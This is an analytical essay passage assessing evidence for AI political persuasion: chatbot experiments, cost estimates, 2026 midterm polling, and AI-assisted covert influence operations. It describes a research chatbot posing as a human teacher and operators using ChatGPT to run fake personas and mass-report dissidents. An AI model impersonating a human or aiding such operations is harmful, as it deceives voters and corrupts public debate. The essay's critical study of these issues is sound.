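| Share who reply | 0.4%, as with the unpaid Meta ad | 10%, the vendor's upper figure | 30 to 750 |
| Share of repliers who stay | 10% | 100%, if any reply leads to a real conversation | 85 to 850 |
| Share of conversations that change a vote | 1%, a sceptical guess | 20%, an optimistic guess | 26 to 510 |
| Share of changes that last | 15%, as after five to ten months | 100%, if texts go out on the eve of the vote | 19 to 128 |
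| Share the other side cancels | 100% | 0% | 0 to 128 |

Reach matters most, since its two parts together could be anywhere from 0.04% to 10%, a 250-fold range, compared with a 20-fold range for persuasiveness. It also has more room to grow. With the example's reach, raising persuasiveness from one vote in twenty conversations to a vote in every conversation would increase the gain from 128 votes to 2,550. Getting all million people into a long conversation, with persuasiveness unchanged, would increase it to 50,000. Simon makes the same point when he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the difficult one.

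The second row has such a wide range because the one-hour threshold is a poor measure of how much conversation people had. The conversations in the experiments lasted about six to fourteen minutes, so many people who stopped after half an hour had already had as much conversation as the experiments' participants. A text exchange can also last an hour because someone took a long break between replies. The number of messages would be a better measure, but the essay doesn't give it.

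Multiplying the shares also means assuming that the people who reply are like everyone else, or at least like the participants in experiments. When Chen and colleagues compared transcripts, they found that their survey participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage than the people they had recruited through Meta. A campaign should therefore expect a smaller $e$ than in the laboratory. It could be larger for some audiences if the people who answer a campaign's text are undecided, but many of them will be supporters who already planned to vote for the campaign's side.

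The formula doesn't account for voters annoyed by the texts, and it probably should. One Cleveland voter told NPR that political texts, sometimes five a day, made her "super, super annoyed". In the worked example, 983,000 people receive a text and don't answer. If annoyance lost the campaign one vote for every thousand of them, that would be 983 votes, far more than the chatbot gained. There is no evidence that the rate is that high, but an experiment that measures only people who reply would miss the loss.

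Unlike the other assumptions, cancellation can hide a large effect. If both parties text a million voters with equally good chatbots, each might win over thousands of people without the election result changing, even if no voter hears from both sides. An unchanged result is therefore poor evidence that nobody changed their mind.

This arithmetic produces a large number of votes only if every assumption is favourable. If 10% of people reply, all of them have a real conversation and one in five of them changes their vote, a million texts would yield 20,000 votes, or 2% of the people texted. The 10% reply rate comes from a vendor.

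### What ordinary campaigning achieves

A gain of about a hundred votes per million people looks less like failure when compared with the results of human campaigners. The standard reference is a 2018 meta-analysis by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, which Chen and colleagues cite as evidence that persuasion in the real world often has minimal effects. It covers 49 field experiments on campaign contact in American general elections, and its title includes the word "minimal".

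The lack of visible AI persuasion that Tadepalli describes doesn't rule out AI being more persuasive than people, because ordinary human persuaders mostly don't have visible effects in general elections either. An AI could be several times as good as a human canvasser and still have an effect too small to notice.

A common laboratory figure is that professionally produced video ads move viewers' opinions on policy by about 4.5 points, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The magazine reports shifts of roughly 10 to 14 points from chatbot conversations about legalising psychedelics, which is two or three times as much per person exposed. But an advertiser can pay for an ad that viewers can't skip, and has no equivalent way to make people talk to a chatbot.

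### The cost of persuading a voter

Chen and colleagues combined the two stages, getting exposure and changing minds, into a cost per persuaded voter. They began with two survey experiments to measure each method's effect on people exposed to it.

The first, with 5,198 participants, was about in-state tuition. Some people watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why he supported it. Others talked to a chatbot running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic. Compared with an unrelated video, the chatbot moved opinions by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the teacher's video by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20 points. In half of the conversations, the chatbot posed as Nicole, a 34-year-old teacher from El Paso, which made no difference to the effect.

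The second experiment (5,267 participants) compared a newer Claude model with real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues. Overall, the chatbot was no more persuasive than the ads. The chatbot raised support for in-state tuition by 20 percentage points and the ad by 19. The chatbot moved opinion against a higher minimum wage by about 13 points and the ad by about 10. On transgender people's access to restrooms, the ad moved opinion by 10 points and the chatbot by 6.

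A chatbot built in late 2026 would probably do better than that. In the first experiment, the researchers capped each reply at 60 words and told the AI to build rapport, listen and name the other person's emotions, as in deep canvassing, a method developed for door-to-door campaigns. In the later British experiments, short replies and deep canvassing both made the AI less persuasive. The cap may still be realistic for text messages, since few people want a 300-word message about the minimum wage from an unknown number.

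The cost per persuaded voter is then

$$\text{cost per persuaded voter} = \frac{\text{cost of one exposure}}{\text{lasting effect of one exposure}}.$$

| Method | Cost of one exposure | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta ad | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta ad offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
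| Unskippable YouTube ad | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

The AI costs about five cents per conversation. Nearly all the rest of the money is spent on getting someone to talk to it, so cheaper models would hardly change the totals. The $53 figure includes people who sent only one message. Counting only the 73 people who wrote at least twice raises it to about $73.

Simon cites almost the same range from the published version of the paper, $48 to $75 against $100, as a sign that AI persuasion is cheap. But the chatbots' advantage depends on how the researchers discounted the ads. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the video's laboratory effect would survive in a real YouTube ad. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The calculation uses the lowest answer, 1%, for the ad but assumes the chatbot would keep its full laboratory effect.

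With the median answer, the ad's lasting effect is 0.7 points and the cost per persuaded voter drops from $100 to about $7. The price of an ad matters just as much. Campaign practitioners told the researchers that a thousand views cost about $50 in the 2024 election, while Google's data suggested $2.70 to $8.10. At Google's prices, the ad costs $5 to $16 per persuaded voter even if only 1% of its effect lasts. The chatbot is cheaper only if the ad's price is at the high end of its range and the share of its effect that lasts is at the low end. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that they may be overstating what chatbots can do.

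"Persuaded voter" needs some care too. In this calculation it means one more person who supports in-state tuition five weeks after the conversation. The researchers call these people votes, but somebody can come round on tuition fees and vote exactly as before. (The 5 points are also a slightly odd choice. The paper's appendix gives 7 points for the tuition question, and 5 is close to the average over three related questions. With 7, every method would be almost 30% cheaper and the ranking wouldn't change.)

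Chatbots are also limited by how many people will talk to them. The paid survey panel has about 110,000 active American users, so talking to all of them would persuade 5,500. Showing the $1 offer to 130 million adults on Meta, about half the country's adult population, would lead to an estimated 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 people. A month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000, even with the ad's effect cut by 99%. The effects per person reached are almost equal, at 0.044 percentage points for the chatbot and 0.05 for the ad. The researchers concluded that chatbots weren't a substantially greater threat than existing methods of mass persuasion, but warned that this could change as more people use them.

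### Why small effects are hard to detect

Suppose an experimenter divides voters into two arms of $n$ people, has a chatbot contact one arm, and compares the shares who vote for the candidate. If that share is around $p$, chance alone makes the difference between the arms wobble with a standard error of $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, $\delta$ must be about 2.8 standard errors. Squaring and rearranging gives

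$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}.$$

In a close race $p$ is about 0.5, so $n$ is $4/\delta^2$. Detecting an effect of one percentage point takes about 40,000 people in each arm. Because $\delta$ is squared, detecting a tenth of a point takes a hundred times as many, or 4 million.

The effect in the worked example is even smaller, between 0.0085 and 0.017 points across everyone texted. Detecting the larger of these would take about 140 million people per arm, or 280 million in total, which is more than the adult population of the United States. A campaign that texted a random half of its list and compared the two halves could not detect an effect this small. An analyst could not find it by comparing the vote with the polls either, because polling errors can be a point or more.

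### A field experiment that could settle it

Most of that sample is wasted on people who never reply. Randomising after the reply avoids this. Everyone gets the same opening text, and software assigns each person who answers to a persuasive chatbot or an active control. Both arms then contain only people who replied, so those who ignored the message don't dilute the comparison.

In the worked example, if 10–20% of repliers stay and one in twenty of those changes a vote, the average effect among all repliers is 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Detecting an effect of that size takes 40,000 to 160,000 repliers per arm. At a reply rate of 1.7%, the campaign would have to text roughly 5 to 19 million people. This is a 59-fold reduction, and in general the reduction is $1/r$, where $r$ is the reply rate. One vendor had already sent 2.5 million texts by July 2026, so a national party or several pooled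 campaigns could run a test this large.

Randomising people only after they reply would miss those the text annoyed, so a decisive trial also needs an arm that receives nothing. With 4 million people per arm, that comparison could detect only fairly large backlashes, of about a tenth of a point. Adding a third group of repliers who talk to human volunteers would test the essay's premise directly, by showing whether AI is still more persuasive than people when the audience hasn't signed up for an experiment. Contacting some people in September and others in the final week would show how much of the effect fades before the vote.

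The trial should measure voting. American states keep public records of who voted, so the experimenters can measure everyone's turnout without asking. Ballots are secret, so for the choice of candidate they have to rely on a survey, preferably one with no visible connection to the texts, so that people don't say what they think the sender wants to hear. Many won't answer. Chen and colleagues lost about a third of their paid participants within five weeks, and voters who had only replied to a text would be much harder to find again. If one in ten answers the survey, the trial needs ten times as many repliers. Adjusting for party registration and past turnout can reduce that number, by half if they predict half of the variation in how people vote.

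The alternative is to randomise whole precincts and measure the effect from the official returns. This needs no survey and captures backlash and conversations between neighbours. But it loses the statistical precision gained by randomising people after they reply, so it could detect only effects much larger than the one in the example.

A campaign may have run something like this privately. Firms that sell AI texting told NPR that their clients are reluctant to go public, partly because they want to protect their "secret sauce" and don't know how voters would react to learning they had been texting with a machine.

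## The 2026 US midterm elections as a test

The midterms of 3 November 2026 were the first American elections in which campaigns spent substantial sums on advertising made with AI, and Republicans, who paid for most of it, lost badly. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, projects that Democrats will win the national House vote by about 14 points. Democrats also flipped Senate seats in eight states, including Texas, Kansas and Mississippi, which very few people had predicted, according to AllSides' *What the Polls Missed about the Midterms* (2026). Tadepalli treats the election as the obvious first place to look for AI persuasion outside experiments, and finds none.

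### What the $187 million measures

Tadepalli writes that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, citing a 29 October release from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising. The project counts ads "generated or enhanced" with AI tools, so an ad in which AI altered one image presumably counts in full. Its researchers find the ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for AI visuals in the advertising they already track, according to the project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). They had found 33 such ads by May and 164 by early September, when spending on them had reached just under $80 million.

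*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that the final figure is more than 3,000 times what campaigns spent in the 2024 cycle, which puts the 2024 figure below about $62,000. The figure is the cost of promoting the ads, not the cost of making them. If AI's main benefit to a campaign is saving the cost of a film crew, that benefit will affect votes only through how the campaign uses the savings.

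The Wesleyan researchers call their total an undercount, and Tadepalli agrees that the true figure is probably higher. How the researchers find the ads matters more to his argument than the exact total. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, so a search for disclaimers misses most of them. The researchers have to spot the rest by eye or read about them in the news, and AI images that pass for ordinary footage are the hardest to spot. The list therefore over-represents ads that look artificial, which are also the most likely to put viewers off.

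Tadepalli attributes about 90% of the spending to Republicans, while Deck attributes 90% of the *ads* to Republican-affiliated groups. The two shares could differ widely if a few expensive ads came from the other side, but here they are close. EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that Republican-affiliated sponsors accounted for 88% of the spending across 220 ads when the total stood at $137 million in October.

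However, total ad spending had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so AI ads made up less than 3% of it.

These ads also have little in common with the chatbots in the experiments. *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?* (Shuham, 2026) describes one that a Republican group released in April against Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio. It shows a lifelike fake Brown lingering at the end of a birthday party while the hosts complain that he won't leave. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) reports that ads in California showed a mayoral candidate as Batman and a candidate for governor as a gladiator. The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), noted that other ads put Democrats next to Hillary Clinton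 or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

In ads like these, AI supplies the pictures, but a strategist presumably still decided that voters should think of Brown as a guest who has overstayed. In the experiments, the model chose the arguments, produced dozens of factual claims and answered the listener's objections. If an AI ad fails, the fault lies in the idea, the production or the airtime, so we learn very little from it about a model that can out-argue a champion debater.

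### Whether the ads worked

Citing Poynter, a journalism institute, Tadepalli says the campaigns themselves acknowledged that the ads weren't very effective. NPR's post-election report, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026), also suggests the ads had little effect. In it, Republican strategists say that campaigns are still learning how to use AI in ads and have a lot left to try.

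These are the opinions of strategists who had just lost. They know that their candidate lost, but not what the margin would have been without the ad. "Still learning" also leaves open whether the ads failed because AI footage doesn't persuade anyone or because the campaigns used it badly. The strategists may well be right, but their judgement adds little evidence beyond the election result.

The Texas Senate race is the best single case for Tadepalli. The Democrat James Talarico won even though he was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the cycle, with opponents using AI to show him doing or saying things he hadn't. But Republicans also had a large advantage in ordinary advertising. According to the Wesleyan figures, the Republican side spent about $130 million on ads in the race in the four weeks to 25 October, and the Democratic side spent about $56 million. Talarico's victory is therefore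 as much evidence against the effectiveness of ads in general as against that of AI ads.

The same is true nationally. Pro-Republican advertisers outspent their rivals in Senate races by $267 million to $196 million between 28 September and 11 October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 elections* (2026). The usual conclusion is that television advertising has a modest effect and Republicans were running in a very bad year, not that advertising has no effect.

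AI ads could also have lost Republicans votes. Democrats mostly avoided them and tried to make them an issue, presenting them as signs of a party that "doesn't care about the truth". That wording comes from the Washington Post's summary of their message, quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP's AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026). Political actors were already wary of generative AI because they expected the media and the public to react badly, according to a November 2025 study cited by the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

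There is a little evidence that audiences dislike AI ads. Greenwood (2026), in *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds*, reports that consumers were more likely to prefer ads made by people. But liking an ad is a poor guide to whether it works, since plenty of people say they hate attack ads. A backlash would also complicate Tadepalli's reading, because an ad that won some voters and repelled as many others would have the same net effect as an ad that everybody ignored.

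Nobody appears to have published a randomised test of AI ads from the midterms, though one would be fairly cheap to run. A campaign could film a script with actors, generate a second version with AI, randomly assign people in an online audience to see one of the two versions or an unrelated ad, and then survey everyone. Comparing the two versions would show how much more or less persuasive the AI footage makes the ad, and comparing either with the unrelated ad would show whether the script persuades anyone.

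### The chatbots that texted voters

AI text canvassing is much closer to what the experimenters tested, because a model holds the conversation. Tadepalli concludes that "even this didn't work", though he thinks it is where one might expect AI to do well. His evidence is one campaign's 1.7% reply rate and the small share of repliers who stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

Those are measurements of reach, and they don't show whether the people who replied changed their opinions. CBS News published the article he cites on 30 October, four days before the election, so the figures could not have reflected how anybody voted. The numbers don't support the claim that the conversations failed, and at that reply rate even successful conversations would have changed too few votes for anyone to notice.

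Persuasion often wasn't the main purpose either. CBS News describes chatbots that record what voters care about and, "in some cases", try to change their minds. Its main example is Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House in heavily Republican West Virginia, who adopted the chatbots to help voters "feel seen and listened to". A campaign could consider such a tool a success if it produced a list of local complaints.

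The technology was also not yet in wide use. NPR reported in July that Convos, one of the firms selling it, had worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was about halfway to its 2026 target of more than 100. Nathan Rifkin, whose company does texting and fundraising for progressives, told NPR that the risks outweighed the benefits, partly because people can get a chatbot to say something horrific in a candidate's voice. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a nonprofit that helps Democrats with digital marketing, thought campaigns had ruined political texting by overusing it and that AI was a poor way to fix a medium people already hate.

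Some vendors report success. TelcoNews, a trade publication, published figures from the companies behind IONCandidate. The product's best response rate was 4.77%, nearly five times what the companies describe as the industry standard. In one campaign focused on Washington, nearly 71,000 texts drew a 2% response, and nearly 14% of those who engaged became donors, making 115 contributions. A 2% response is about 1,400 people, and 14% of those would be nearly 200 donors, so "engaged" must refer to a smaller group of around 800. Without a control group, the figures can't show how many of these donors would have given after a text from a volunteer, or with no text at all.

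It isn't clear which party gained more from chatbots. NPR's sources thought Republicans were adopting AI texting faster, but said it was hard to know how many campaigns used it. The named examples, however, lean Democratic. Parsi is a Democrat, and the group behind the texts in Wisconsin's court election supported the liberal candidate. The polling argument depends on knowing which side used AI more. Republicans clearly used it more for ads, but nobody has published a count for conversations, which the experiments study.

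### The polling argument

Tadepalli considers the polling errors his most compelling evidence. He expects effective AI persuasion to produce a late swing, and Republicans did most of the AI advertising, so they should have beaten their polls if it worked. Instead, polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, according to the 12 November Washington Post article he cites.

The direction of the error is right, and Morris found an error of similar size in a broader calculation. It covers the House generic ballot (which asks which party people will vote for) and the Senate, House and governor races with at least 95% of votes counted. Democrats' margin relative to Republicans was 3.5 points better than in the polling averages from the final three weeks. Polls since 1998 have typically missed the margin by about 2.8 points in either direction. The 2026 miss was the fourth largest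 in Morris's data, after 2020, 1998 and 2016.

So the error was a bit worse than usual. It was also bigger in the races people watched most closely (almost 10 points in Georgia and about 9 in Texas and North Carolina), so an average over "key races" will tend to exceed the overall average.

An AI effect of any plausible size would disappear inside errors like these. Suppose a party's whole advertising budget moves the margin by $S$ points, AI ads make up a share $a$ of the budget, and each dollar of AI advertising works $k$ times as well as an ordinary dollar. The extra swing from using AI is then

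$$\text{extra swing} = S \times a \times (k - 1).$$

If Republicans spent half of the $7 billion, the roughly $168 million that went to their AI ads was about 5% of their budget. Suppose the whole budget produces a 2-point swing and AI ads work twice as well as ordinary ones. The extra swing is 2 × 0.05 × 1, or 0.1 points. Even ads that worked five times as well would add only 0.4 points. The swing could be larger in a race with a higher share of AI ads, but a candidate's AI share would have to be very high for the swing to approach a typical polling error.

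Most of the money was also spent too early to cause a late swing. The Wesleyan count had reached $137 million by mid-October, 73% of the eventual $187 million, and Morris's polling averages cover only the final three weeks. If an AI ad won over a voter in September, the October polls would already reflect it. The share spent late may be even smaller, since some of the last $50 million could be for older ads that the researchers found late. An ad from April might have lost most of its effect by November, and would then show up in neither the final polls nor the result.

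#### Why the polls were wrong

Pollsters have a good explanation for the miss that has nothing to do with persuasion. To forecast an election from a poll of the public, many pollsters use a likely-voter model, which gives less weight to respondents who seem unlikely to vote. Models that relied heavily on whether people had voted in the past seem to have done worst. Morris and Nir (2026) point out in *How the polls underestimated the Democrats* that there was a surge of new and infrequent voters in 2026. Those models would have given less weight to many of them. Democrats won by 71% to 25% among people who voted in 2026 after skipping the 2024 election.

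Morris tests this with his own newsletter's polls. Respondents in September and October who said they would *definitely* vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, against a projected result of 14, so by that measure the polls slightly overestimated Democrats. Tadepalli's reasoning, applied to those respondents, would imply that Republicans beat their polls by about a point and that perhaps the AI ads had worked. That would be a bad inference too, but it shows that the sign of the polling error, on which Tadepalli's argument depends, can change with how a pollster defines a likely voter.

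The same polling also recorded how people had voted in 2024, which allows a more direct check for late persuasion. Between 13 and 19 October, 9% of Trump's 2024 voters who were sure to vote planned to back Democrats for the House. In the Voter Poll, a survey of people who took part in the election, 7% of Trump's 2024 voters had backed Democrats. Harris's voters favored Democrats over Republicans by 97% to 2% in both surveys.

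| 2024 vote | Democrat / Republican, mid-October | Democrat / Republican, election |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | 9% / 89% | 7% / 91% |
| Harris | 97% / 2% | 97% / 2% |
| Did not vote | 70% / 22% | 71% / 25% |

On these figures, very few people changed sides in the last two or three weeks. The only movement is a couple of points of Trump voters returning to the Republicans, which is within the margin of error and often happens as an election approaches. This is better evidence against a large late effect than the overall polling error is, because it doesn't depend on guessing turnout. However, it comes from a single pollster, and Morris warns that comparing samples would miss the error that arises if Trump voters who had switched to the Democrats were less willing to answer surveys.

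Garcia (2026) notes in *The tortured pollsters department* that polls underestimated Democrats for the second year in a row. In North Carolina's Senate race, the poll most favorable to the Democrat, Roy Cooper, showed him 15 points ahead the day before the election, and he won by 19.5. If polls made much the same error in 2025, before most of the AI advertising, the cause is probably pollsters' methods or who turns out to vote.

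#### Where the money went

Campaigns spend where a race looks close and leave when it looks lost, which makes it hard to learn anything by matching spending to results. Pro-Republican spending had dropped considerably in Georgia and North Carolina by late October, when Democrats accounted for 93% of ad spending in Georgia and 84% in North Carolina. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, said the battleground was moving away from those states "and into redder territory". Republicans had probably seen the Democratic landslides coming and moved their money, but someone looking only at the final numbers could conclude that Democratic ads had produced the landslides.

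The opposite pattern is just as misleading. A party that is behind may try a risky new method because it has little to lose, and the method will then appear in many defeats. Parsi's chatbot campaign in West Virginia fits that description, and some of the Republican AI ads might too.

Texas and Georgia make for an interesting comparison all the same. Republicans paid for about two thirds of the late advertising in the Texas race and only 7% of it in Georgia, yet the polls underestimated the Democrat by nearly the same amount in both. Whatever the polls missed, it doesn't seem to have depended much on who was advertising in the last weeks, with AI or without it. (Two states are not many, of course, and they differ in a hundred other ways.)

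#### AI that nobody counted

Ads are only the most visible use of AI in campaigns. In April, Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) described Republicans testing ads on models that predict how voters will respond. It also described them using MiroFish, a platform that uses simulated people to forecast how events such as the end of the Iran war might affect public opinion. Another program, EyesOver, scans millions of social media sites a day for shifts in mood. Wesleyan's spending total includes none of this. It would also leave out a Democratic team that drafted its scripts with a chatbot and then filmed real people, as well as voters who asked a chatbot about the candidates on their own initiative.

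Axios reported mostly Republican uses of AI, so counting them would probably strengthen the premise that Republicans relied on AI more. But these tools help campaigns decide what to say, and a human or an ordinary ad still does the persuading. If both parties also used AI to help with writing, some of its effect would have cancelled out.

### How much the result should change a reader's mind

The polling error can be turned into a rough number. Suppose that polls miss by a random amount each cycle, equally often in each direction and following a bell curve. An average miss of 2.8 points then implies a standard deviation, $\sigma$, of about 3.5. Let $m$ be the actual miss in the Republicans' favour, which was −3.5 points, and let $\delta$ be the late swing to Republicans that AI supposedly produced on top of the usual error. The result is more likely with no AI effect than with an effect of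 $\delta$ by a factor of

$$\frac{P(m \mid 0)}{P(m \mid \delta)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{(m-\delta)^2 - m^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

A reader who began with even odds between "no effect" and an effect of a particular size should update as follows.

| Supposed late swing from AI (points of margin) | Factor in favour of no effect | Belief in the effect falls from 50% to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.03 | 49% |
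| 1 | 1.4 | 42% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 23% |
| 5 | 12 | 8% |

These numbers depend on the assumptions and on a history of about fifteen election cycles. If turnout models explain most of the miss, as Morris thinks, then $m$ should be closer to zero, and the evidence against a swing of one to three points is weaker.

The election is therefore decent evidence against the most alarming prediction, that a party could buy AI-made ads and gain several points in the final weeks. It provides almost no evidence on whether AI ads might be worth a tenth of a point, which is about what the spending figures would suggest even if the ads were twice as good as ordinary ones.

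The midterms should change our views about conversational AI even less. Few campaigns used it, few voters responded, and no one knows which party used it more, so there was no particular result to expect even if chatbots do persuade people. Someone who believed before the election that a chatbot moves a willing listener several points, but that hardly any voters are willing listeners, would have predicted roughly what happened.

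## Influence operations and fake accounts

American campaigns had reasons to be cautious with AI, since a chatbot could embarrass the candidate by saying something horrific, and voters might resent the texts. Tadepalli next considers covert operators, who have no candidate to embarrass. He calls their efforts "the most motivated and unscrupulous attempts at AI persuasion" and concludes that they don't work either. His main evidence is their scores on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure that investigators use to compare influence operations. A low score is weaker evidence against persuasion than he suggests.

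### What the Breakout Scale measures

Nimmo (2020) designed *The Breakout Scale* for investigators who find an influence operation while it is still running. They can't survey its audience before and after, and they usually don't know what the operators wanted. But they can see whether a message has spread from the community where the operators planted it to other communities, other platforms, the news media or public figures. Nimmo calls each of these jumps a breakout.

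| Category | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | The content stays in one community on one platform | A burst of 15,000 Polish tweets in 2017 that died out within a couple of hours |
| Two | It spreads to other communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading | Spamouflage Dragon, a pro-Chinese spam network on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter |
| Three | It spreads on several platforms | The Pizzagate and QAnon conspiracy theories before the mainstream press covered them |
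| Four | Mainstream media carry it | A false story about Qatar's World Cup, from an Iranian operation, that Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | A celebrity or politician repeats it | The actor Woody Harrelson sharing a false claim about 5G networks and COVID-19 |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | The Russian hack of the Democratic National Committee in 2016, after which several senior officials resigned |

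An operation's score can change over time. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll operation in St Petersburg, had little success spreading its content in 2014, reached Category Six in 2016, and had fallen back to limited spread on a single platform by October 2019.

An operation can reach any category without changing anyone's mind. In May 2016 the agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston, and the invitation to one of them encouraged people to bring guns. Fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters and about 60 counter-protesters came, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo puts the episode in Category Six because of the guns, though he doubts that it achieved much. The scale can also miss real influence. If an operator persuaded one minister in a private exchange, no message would have spread. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes a related criticism,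 that the scale suits operations that need to go viral but has limits for others.

Breakout categories also do not meet the standard in SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations?* (2026), which requires comparing what happened with what would probably have happened without the operation.

Tadepalli takes a score of 2 or lower to mean that an operation gained no traction with real audiences, which is slightly too strong. All the reactions to Spamouflage Dragon came from its own accounts, but some posts in the Internet Research Agency's 2019 Instagram campaign, also in Category Two, drew reactions from users outside the operation.

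### What investigators have found since 2024

The scores come from OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, published in May 2024. It documented five operations, none of which scored above 2. Many of them used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli describes the operations in OpenAI's reports as Russian, Chinese and Iranian, but an Israeli firm, STOIC, ran one of the first five. According to Michigan Public (2024), STOIC used OpenAI's tools to generate articles and comments, then spread them through fake accounts.

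The five operations in the report used the models OpenAI offered by the spring of 2024, when most studies found AIs about as persuasive as ordinary people. The AIs that beat champion debaters did so between October 2025 and May 2026. Since the operators had no superhuman persuaders, their failure doesn't show whether such AIs work outside the laboratory.

The later reports are therefore a better test. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had disrupted more than 40 networks, including scam and hacking operations, and that operators often added AI to the way they already worked. The full report from February, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), includes four covert influence cases. In one, a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to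 Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), but the same user had it edit status reports on a much wider effort.

Much of this activity isn't persuasion, as that wider effort shows. One tactic, according to MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026), was to run thousands of fake accounts that reported dissidents' accounts to the platforms. This can silence a critic without changing anyone's opinion, and it could succeed completely without any breakout.

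#### Two Chinese campaigns about American technology

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two sets of ChatGPT accounts that likely originated in China. Those behind the first set posed as Americans and blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills. They had ChatGPT write short comments and draw comic strips, which they posted on X next to links to genuine news stories. Those behind the second set criticised American tariffs and technology policy, and asked ChatGPT for colloquial comments in bulk, with short character limits. Most of the posts got little or no visible engagement, and OpenAI put the activity in Category One.

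These groups also used ChatGPT for a lot of office work. The first group used it to write code for automated logins, tidy lists of usernames and polish work reports. One such report discussed how to build believable Facebook accounts around daily life, test topics and formats, buy ads and keep backup accounts ready. This group was probably a social media team at a private company working for provincial governments in China. A contractor like that may care more about having plenty of activity to report to its clients than about changing Americans' minds, so "most motivated" may be the wrong description.

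Neither group did anything much like the long conversations in the experiments, and short comments give up the AIs' advantage in throughput.

#### The operation that scored higher

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes an operation at the lower end of Category Three. Tadepalli's essay, published in November, cites only the first report, so its readers wouldn't know that a later operation had scored above 2.

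The operation promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel with an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. The institute claimed on its website to have experts including Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. OpenAI's investigators checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copied, including a paper on migration that the institute credited to an Australian professor of food science.

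Typical posts got few views. The higher score seems to come mostly from a set of Telegram channels with roughly 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. One operator had ChatGPT make logos for a dozen channels. If all twelve were that size, they would have 120,000 to 240,000 followers combined, before subtracting fake accounts and duplicates.

However, that audience shouldn't be attributed to ChatGPT. The operators used it to write posts promoting the institute, German-language posts for one of the channels, and replies to Substack users. For the other channels, OpenAI mentions only logos and summaries, and the website's articles and country reports didn't come from its models. AI therefore had a supporting role in the operation that spread most widely, which makes the operation poor evidence either for or against AI persuasion.

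#### Reports from outside OpenAI

In September 2024, *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) identified at least 686 accounts on X that used language models to reply to real users' posts about American elections. The accounts had conservative personas and opposed Democrats in general elections and some Republicans in primaries.

Citizen Lab's *We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025) exposed PRISONBREAK, an AI-enabled operation aimed at Iran. Citizen Lab thinks an Israeli government agency or a close contractor most likely ran it. Genuine engagement appeared limited, but some posts reached tens of thousands of views. The operators had placed those posts in large communities on X and may have paid to promote them. Their reach came from access to an existing audience, which has little to do with how well a model argues.

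Other findings give only a number of accounts or posts. Nitzberg (2026), in *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*, reports that X's safety team found 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which were posting about American AI and energy policy. Zimmermann (2026), in *Inauthentic social media activity sought to sow distrust in midterms, report finds*, reports an estimate by Cyabra, a firm that sells detection of fake accounts, that inauthentic accounts made 18.7% of the Election Day posts on X about five midterm races. If that is right, fake accounts were a large part of the conversation, but people can run such accounts without AI, and the posts may have had no readers. An operation that spreads distrust of elections would also not cause the swing toward one party that Tadepalli looks for in the polls.

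### The accounts that defended Nvidia

Tadepalli's example from social media is a network that supported the chipmaker Nvidia. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, an investigation by the watchdog group the Midas Project, found more than 400 apparent sockpuppets (accounts whose owners pretend to be someone else) on X, Bluesky and Reddit. Since November 2025 they had posted thousands of times, mostly against the export controls that limit which AI chips American companies can sell to China. The network also supported the Rapid Support Forces in Sudan's civil war.

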